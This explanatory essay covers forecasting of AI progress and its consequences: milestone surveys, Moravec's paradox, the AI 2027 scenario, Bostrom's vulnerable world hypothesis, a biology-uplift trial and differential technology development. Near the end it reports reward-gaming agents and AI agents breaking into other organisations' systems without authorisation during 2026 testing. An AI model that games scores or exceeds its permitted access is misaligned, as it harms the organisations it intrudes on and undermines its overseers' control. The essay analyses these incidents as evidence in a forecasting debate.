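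The surveys also include a question about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Its dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey | Respondents | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
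|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These two medians make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Yet in every survey, the researchers surveyed put the automation of all occupations more than 50 years after the automation of all tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that some respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, or that thinking about particular jobs first may have changed their expectations.

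Forecasts for when AI will be able to do every task have also moved separately from forecasts for the steps towards it. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for every task together moved 13 years earlier. Of the 32 milestones in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives another example, from a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers. Among those who had also answered the 2016 survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents as a whole expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. The comparison is loose because these results come from different sets of people and the two surveys worded many questions differently.

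### Scoring the order

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 milestones in March 2023, in an analysis for AI Impacts. By his count, the researchers had expected nine to happen by then, and ten had. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and the researchers scored 0.21, while answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25.

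The researchers' forecasts were modestly successful. Levermore found that they would have scored worse if all their forecasts had been later or sooner by a factor of 1.5, so they were about right on the overall pace up to 2023. But a Brier score on a single date doesn't measure whether milestones arrived in the predicted order.

Kendall's tau does. It compares every possible pair of milestones. A pair is concordant if the two arrived in the predicted order and discordant if they arrived the other way round. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n$ milestones,

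$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A perfect ordering scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

Seven of the 2016 milestones have a reasonably clear date for their first public demonstration.

| Milestone | Median forecast, years from 2016 | Reached | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 (2020) | July 2019 | Pluribus |
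| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 (2024) | September 2022 | Whisper |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 (2024) | July 2021 | Codex |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 (2025) | March 2020 | Agent57 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 9.6 (2026) | March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 (2026) | November 2022 | ChatGPT |
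| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 (2050) | November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |

Some of these dates are debatable. Pluribus beat professional players but never entered the World Series of Poker. GPT-4 got the top grade in an American school history exam that includes essays, but ChatGPT had already been writing passable history essays for months. DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam math competition, where the best student scored 90.

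Seven milestones make 21 pairs, of which four are discordant: Atari and Python both came before speech transcription, Atari came before Python, and ChatGPT's answers came before GPT-4's essays. The other 17 are concordant, so tau is (17 − 4)/21, or 0.62. A random ordering would do at least this well about 3 per cent of the time.

Nearly all of this success comes from correctly placing poker first and the Putnam contest last. Among the other five milestones, only six of the ten pairs came in the predicted order, and tau falls to 0.2. A random ordering of five would do at least that well 41 per cent of the time. The median forecasts for those five were all within about two years of each other, so the researchers had not claimed to be confident about their order.

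All seven milestones also arrived early, one of them by about 25 years. This is partly a selection effect, because the table includes only milestones that have an arrival date, and a late milestone can't have one yet.

Tau can change a great deal depending on whether a contested milestone counts as met. The researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II after six years. In October 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players, but it did not clearly beat the very best. *Atari early*, a post about the Atari milestone, describes the StarCraft milestone as close but not resolved exactly as stated. Tau for the eight milestones is 0.71 if AlphaStar counts and 0.29 if StarCraft is treated as still unmet.

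Leaving out unmet milestones also biases the result. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, earlier than every milestone in the table except poker. Robots have folded laundry in public demonstrations, but none has clearly met that standard. Adding laundry to the original seven as an unmet milestone creates six discordant pairs and one concordant pair, which again reduces tau to 0.29.

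Adding mathematical research to the seven milestones has the opposite effect, raising tau to 0.71. The researchers predicted it would come last, in 2059, and it does come after everything in the table, whether or not AI has now reached it. A score based only on completed milestones therefore leaves out both the worst mistakes about order and some of the easiest correct predictions.

A milestone may also go unmet because nobody has tried hard to reach it. The researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds before any other milestone, by 2019, and *Atari early* found it overdue. Grace and colleagues define a "feasible" milestone as one that one of the best-resourced labs could reach in less than a year if it chose to. A large lab might have reached the Angry Birds milestone on time if it had cared about the game.

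Researchers may never agree on a date for the most important milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22 per cent thought that AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed, but 52 per cent thought that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough.

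### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's paradox is the general claim that skills people find hard are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they are complicated. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not very good at it.

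The survey respondents mostly predicted the opposite. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry in 2022 and do mathematical research in 2059. In 2023 they expected a robot to install the wiring in a new house in 2040, five years before they expected AI to routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals. They most often chose computing and mathematical jobs when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable. They may have overestimated the difficulty of work they knew well.

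So far Moravec has predicted the order better than they did. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included computer-checkable proofs, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Journals have not yet had time to review them, and people may dispute how autonomous the work was. But AI is clearly much closer to the mathematics milestone than to wiring a house, which no robot is known to have done alone.

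Programming fits the paradox too. It takes people years to learn, and AI could write simple algorithms by 2021. Using a computer is easier for people, and most office workers can click through a website without training. In 2024, researchers introduced OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, and the best AI agent completed about 12 per cent. By early 2026, the best models scored about as well as people. Computer use lagged behind programming, as the paradox suggests, but only by a few years.

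Perception does not fit Moravec's prediction well. He grouped it with movement as hard for computers, but AI transcribed speech about as well as a typical person three years before it could match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Image recognition also improved enormously after 2012, long before AI was competent at proofs.

The available training data may explain this pattern better than evolution does. Companies could train models on huge collections of recorded speech, labelled photographs, text and code. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers, so a model can be trained on millions of attempts. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and how they move while folding shirts, and training a robot on real shirts is slow and sometimes breaks the robot. If this explanation is right, robotics could catch up quickly once companies have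 collected enough data or built good enough simulations. The evolutionary explanation alone would give less reason to expect that.

The paradox also leaves out tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as sorting a short list, and tasks that are hard for both. It is a useful warning against judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people, but it isn't enough to put a whole list of milestones in order.

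### Brain emulation as a rival route

Some forecasters once thought that machine intelligence might come from whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working simulation of it on a computer. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and included emulation among the research approaches that might contribute to human-level machines. The economist Robin Hanson devoted *The Age of Em* (2016) to a world run by emulations, and he thought emulations could well arrive before other kinds of human-level AI.

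Since then the two routes have progressed at very different speeds. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a working simulation requires more than a wiring diagram. Meanwhile, language models pass professional exams and write software.

Which of these two routes came first mattered to people planning for safety, because each posed different problems. An emulation would start with a particular person's memories and values, whereas a trained network acquires its behaviour from data and feedback. A strategist in 2010 who was confident that somebody would eventually build human-level machines would still not have known which problems to work on first.

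### Testing the "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, forecasts a sequence in more detail. It describes how AI might progress from 2025 until companies automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence, all within 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He also says they accepted that a detailed story is more useful but less likely to be true. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening as described, the chance that all ten do is 35 per cent.

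In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule.

| Stage in the scenario | Step | What had happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Computer-using assistants appear, but few people use them | Happened |
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents start to change programmers' work | Happened |
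| Late 2025 | The leading company's model is especially good at helping AI research | Partly: it helped with coding, much less with other research |
| Late 2025 | Models could help hackers and makers of biological weapons | Seemed on track |
| Late 2025 | The leading company is three to nine months ahead | Wrong: the lead was two months at most |

This is encouraging for the predicted sequence, but it is a weak test. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and they admit that some were already true at publication. The 2025 part also has only two stages, which leaves little room for steps to come in the wrong order. Even so, one step probably came early. The scenario placed the danger of AI helping people make biological weapons in late 2025, but Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give such help. The most important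 steps, from automated coding to superintelligence, come later in the scenario.

The numerical predictions did worse. Across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. If each prediction counts equally instead of each category, the average is 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent, but this gives a lot of weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions.

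The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

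The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high, which accounts for part of the apparent slowness. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to that original figure.

At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own forecasts had shifted later during 2025. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

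### Smooth averages and uneven skills

Overall measures of AI progress have been much steadier than the record of individual milestones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about six times in 29 months, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, in August 2025.

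Even a smooth trend can change speed. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 13-fold at the first rate and about 290-fold at the second. METR later reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

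Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The growth in computing power that made deep learning practical probably helps to keep both trends steady, but so does averaging. If 100 skills each arrive early or late with a standard deviation of three years, and the errors are independent, the average arrival date has a standard deviation of only 0.3 years. A forecaster could then predict the average very well and still have little idea which skill will come next.

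Forecasts of particular results have been both too high and too low. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. The same forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that they somewhat overestimated progress overall, but not by enough to justify a large change of mind.

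The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a long-term panel of AI experts, found instead in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The two groups had different members and forecast different things, so both findings can be right. Together, the findings are a reason not to correct every AI forecast in the same direction.

Experts also disagree widely about individual achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the institute's 2025 figures on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a few famous mathematical problems with a $1 million reward) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of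 these problems. If that work meets the prize's terms, the 2023 survey's median forecast of 2050 will have been more than 20 years too late.

Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what will follow. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, the company Barnett and colleagues founded. It argues that a crucial difference between their timelines is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards machines that can do everything people can.

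## Whether consequences and dangers can be foreseen

A forecaster who knows what AI will be able to do still has to work out its effects, since people may use a capability in many ways or not at all. Bostrom expects it to be easier to foresee which capabilities people will eventually have than how those capabilities will affect them, because the effects also depend on laws, culture, individual choices and luck.

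Bostrom still thinks prediction is useful. The science policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had argued that preparing for the future takes healthy institutions and an ability to learn, and that predictability is irrelevant. Bostrom answers that people need predictions even to judge which institutions will stay healthy. He adds that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. For example, people may not know where a traveller will be after one hour but still know that she will have arrived after five. The comparison fits a technology's capabilities better than its harms, because the amount of harm usually depends on how people respond along the way.

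### From capability to harm

A dangerous capability does harm only after several further steps, and a forecaster has to estimate something different at each one.

| Step | What a forecaster must estimate |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the technology can do outside tests, and how reliably |
| Access | How many people can get it, along with the skill, money and materials it needs |
| Adoption | How many of them will use it, for what, and how soon |
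| Defence | How many harmful uses other people will prevent, block or repair |
| Harm | How much damage the remaining uses will do, and to whom |

Even the first step is easy to get wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

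For deliberate misuse, the steps multiply together:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times u \times s \times (1-d) \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of people with access, $u$ is the share who try to do harm in a year, $s$ is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody stopped it, $d$ is the share of workable attempts that defences stop, and $L$ is the damage from each success. Suppose a million people have access and one in 100,000 makes an attempt each year, which gives ten attempts a year. If a fifth of these would work and defences stop 90 per cent of those, one attack succeeds every five years on average. If defences stop only 80 per cent, the average number of successful attacks doubles.

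Small errors also compound quickly. If a forecaster underestimates each of the first four terms by a factor of three, she underestimates the number of attacks by a factor of 81. If her errors are independent, some will cancel out, but her estimate will still typically be off by a factor of about nine. The terms can also affect one another. A successful attack may inspire imitators, but it may also frighten governments into paying for better defences.

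### Collingridge's dilemma and unintended consequences

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a general reason why good estimates tend to come late. He argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they could cheaply correct later, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

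The dilemma describes a tendency, and both halves have exceptions. American public-health experts warned in the 1920s that adding lead to petrol would poison people, when the fuel was new and easy to stop. Refiners sold it anyway, and it stayed on sale somewhere in the world until 2021. Conversely, chemists discovered only in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used for decades in refrigerators and spray cans, threatened the ozone layer. Governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production, partly because manufacturers could make substitutes.

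In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner gave a different explanation of why technologies surprise people. He argued that a technology always does more than its makers intend, and that they know this and count on some of the unplanned effects being useful, but seldom plan to prevent harmful ones. The Sámi herders who bought snowmobiles, for example, wanted to travel faster. Once most of them had switched, herding required cash for fuel and repairs, and many families gave it up. Each herder could judge what a snowmobile would do for him, but the result depended on what the other herders did.

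People can foresee a consequence without intending it. The makers of leaded petrol did not intend to poison anybody, but they had heard the warnings. Better forecasts would therefore have helped them less than the herders.

Somebody foresaw one effect of nuclear weapons early, but experts missed another. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes how the physicist Leo Szilard read in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. He later tried to persuade other physicists not to publish on the subject. He saw the danger five years before anyone discovered fission in uranium, but he could not have known then how hard it would be to make the material for a bomb, and so how many countries could build one.

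In 1954 American scientists tested a new hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo. They calculated that it would explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, and at most 8 million, but the actual figure was 15 million. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, but the other did too. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Even in the field they knew best, the scientists misjudged the technology's capability, apart from any question of politics or how people would use it.

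In 1942, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the calculation they got wrong was the one in 1954 rather than the one in 1942.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

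Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

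The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody opposes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Most actors look after their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

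Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A country can destroy its rival's nuclear weapons by striking first |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful | Ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
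| 0 | A hidden risk causes a disaster that nobody wanted | A physics experiment turns the Earth into a strange form of matter |

In a Type 1 case, both ease of use and destructive power matter. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but a single successful team could kill billions if it were a germ that had to be released only once.

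Changing people's motives would help little with this type. Suppose that 100,000 people would destroy civilisation if they could, and that the number needed to do it is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold ranges between 1 and 100,000. Halving the number of willing people protects civilisation only if destroying it takes more than 50,000 people, which has a probability of log₁₀(2)/5, or 6 per cent. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to suggest a reduction in risk of 5 or 10 per cent.

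The completion conjecture roughly predicts that if research continues, people will eventually draw every ball from the urn. Only the colours would then be in doubt, so somebody might stop asking whether a technology will arrive and ask only how dangerous it will be. But in the original picture nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, so the second question is no more useful than the first. Bostrom therefore adds textures that give some clue to a ball's colour, and elastic bands that join some of the balls, so that pulling out one brings others with it.

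How dangerous a technology is also depends partly on the police, treaties and defences in place when it is invented. In Bostrom's account, a technology that would devastate a weakly governed world might do little damage in a better governed one. Bostrom also thinks it is worth trying to influence whether some technologies are invented at all. He thinks it would be hopeless to stop all invention, but sensible to discourage particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium cheaply.

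### Objections to the hypothesis

People have drawn an enormous number of balls and none has been black, which is some evidence that black balls are rare. A black ball might leave few survivors, so most observers would see a clean record whatever the urn contained. But Bostrom's threshold includes disasters that 85 per cent of people survive, and nobody remembers an invention causing one of those either. The record is weaker evidence about future balls if they differ in kind from past ones, as engineered viruses differ from baskets and bicycles.

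The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. It sets no date, so the next invention could always be a black ball. And because it applies unless civilisation has "sufficiently" left the default condition, a defender could explain any disaster by saying governance had not improved enough. To be useful for planning, the hypothesis needs a named technology and an estimate for each step from capability to harm.

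Most of the controversy concerns the remedy. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive Type 1 vulnerabilities would require governments to watch everybody in real time. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers to be checked for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that the urn contains some black balls but denies that worldwide surveillance would help. A government could use such a system to make itself impossible to remove, and living under it might drive more people to violence. Bostrom says almost nothing about these dangers, which he considers well known, and admits that a full assessment would have to include them. Without that assessment, the possible benefits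 he describes aren't enough to show that surveillance would make the world safer.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Many researchers fear that AI could help people with little training make biological weapons. Their evidence has come mostly from written tests, on which AI models often outscore experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can do more in a real laboratory with AI's help.

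The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 got internet access without AI, and 77 got the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Between June and August 2025 they worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions, without being taught the techniques. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

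Five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Before the results, a panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed. The trial refuted their forecast for the AI group, which implied about 21 successes, because only four novices in that group succeeded. Chance could easily explain the error in their forecast for the internet group. The trial did not refute their prediction that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval.

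Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Far more people in both groups grew cells than the planners had expected, given that people usually learn the skill from a mentor.

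These models are now more than a year old, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences and users will get better at asking for help. But a real attempt would be harder in other ways, because it would require obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

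### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger test, in software, of whether a capability produces an effect. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

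Developers who used every generation of AI coding tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes). The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases (versions packaged for users) by 30 per cent. Across four large app stores, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after their release did not.

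Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that work. As a simplified example, suppose the two inputs count equally:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

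Here $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human work of checking it, and $Y$ is finished output. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and adding more code beyond that would have no noticeable effect.

The comparison isn't perfect. AI writes wordy code, which may inflate the early measures, and developers may start using a new tool just before they work harder. When the researchers ran the same test on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, commits rose by 23 per cent. They also counted the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases as zero, because such agents can't publish a release themselves. They had no data on software that companies write for their own use.

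A forecaster who had predicted the growth of finished software from the growth in commits would have been wrong by a factor of six. But the bottlenecks that slow companies, such as the need for reviewers, customers and a working product, may not slow down harm, because a criminal who wants to break into computers needs only code that works once.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject technological determinism, argue that effects of this kind will stay slow. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so they allow that it may transform society. But they distinguish inventing a method from making products, deciding to use them, and making the wider changes that let people benefit. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

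Their evidence is mostly about use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Organisations still mostly rely on decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about individuals, such as who will reoffend. These figures predate AI agents that can do hours of work alone, so they may be a poor guide to the next few years.

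Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main defences belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter can catch the fraud later. If they are right, the dangers of AI depend heavily on things people can still change after its invention. Their argument excludes military AI, which includes some of the uses where competition is strongest.

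*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, the essay could still be right. A better objection is that AI could have some severe effects before most of the economy adopts it. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, the fastest changes happen inside one AI company, which uses its own systems to speed up its research. Hospitals and law firms could take 30 years to adopt AI without slowing that research. The two sides therefore disagree most about whether AI can do great harm, or greatly improve itself, before most people have adopted it.

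Narayanan and Kapoor expected some AI agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. They meant agents trained by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long task, which are notorious for cheating. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during testing. These intrusions count against the prediction, and also against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. In September they published a response, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, in which they seek a middle ground between people who see the intrusions as a failure of computer security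 and those who see them as a failure to give AI the right goals.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of these intrusions, although researchers had warned for years that agents would cheat to get a high score. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the journalist Parmy Olson (2026) writes that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Someone who knew about the boat race could have predicted that an agent would cheat on a test. To predict a break-in, they would also have had to estimate how well the agent could hack, whether it could reach the internet, and how good the defences were at both ends.

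## Changing the order and timing of technologies

Someone can be certain that AI agents will become much better at breaking into computers and still want better security to come first. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to this idea, quotes Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even if a technology is bound to arrive, its effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Bostrom argues that funders can influence all three.

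Bostrom also noticed that scientists use the argument from inevitability selectively. When a politician proposes to cut research into something dangerous, scientists object that somebody else will do the work anyway, but they hardly ever object to extra funding on the same grounds. Bostrom suggests a possible justification. If a technology gives its inventors a small benefit and does everybody a larger harm, a country that expects the harm regardless may as well take the benefit. But this reasoning works only if holding back would not delay the harm.

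### From Bostrom to defensive accelerationism

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for efforts to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He was pessimistic about bans because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. He also feared that with some technologies, such as tiny machines that copy themselves, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could change how fast different technologies advance, and possibly the order in which they arrive. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

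He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in practically every field, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help people quickly build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. *Superintelligence* discusses this under the heading "Preferred order of arrival".

Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk, or 1 per cent if a superintelligence already exists to help. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent. But people might postpone superintelligence so that nanotechnology comes first, and use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. If that cut its risk to 5 per cent,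 the chance of surviving both would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.3 per cent, and it would be better for nanotechnology to come first.

Speeding up all technologies equally would not change the order in which they arrive. The same introduction quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. In his example, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same things would then have happened a hundred years sooner.

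In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted Bostrom's idea for research funders and regulators. They argue that people who try to make innovation responsible usually consider one technology at a time, so they overlook how one technology can reduce the risk from another. They also think the approach can help late in a harmful technology's spread. Solar panels became cheap more than a century after people began burning coal on a large scale, but they still reduce emissions.

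Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more political version in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls it defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to advance technology quickly but favour inventions that protect people without giving anybody more power over them, such as air filters, secure software and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from public instructions.

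People who agree on the general strategy can disagree about which technologies to speed up. In 2002 Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help governments enforce rules. Buterin thinks the authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He points out that governments funded risky virus research before Covid, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the disease was airborne.

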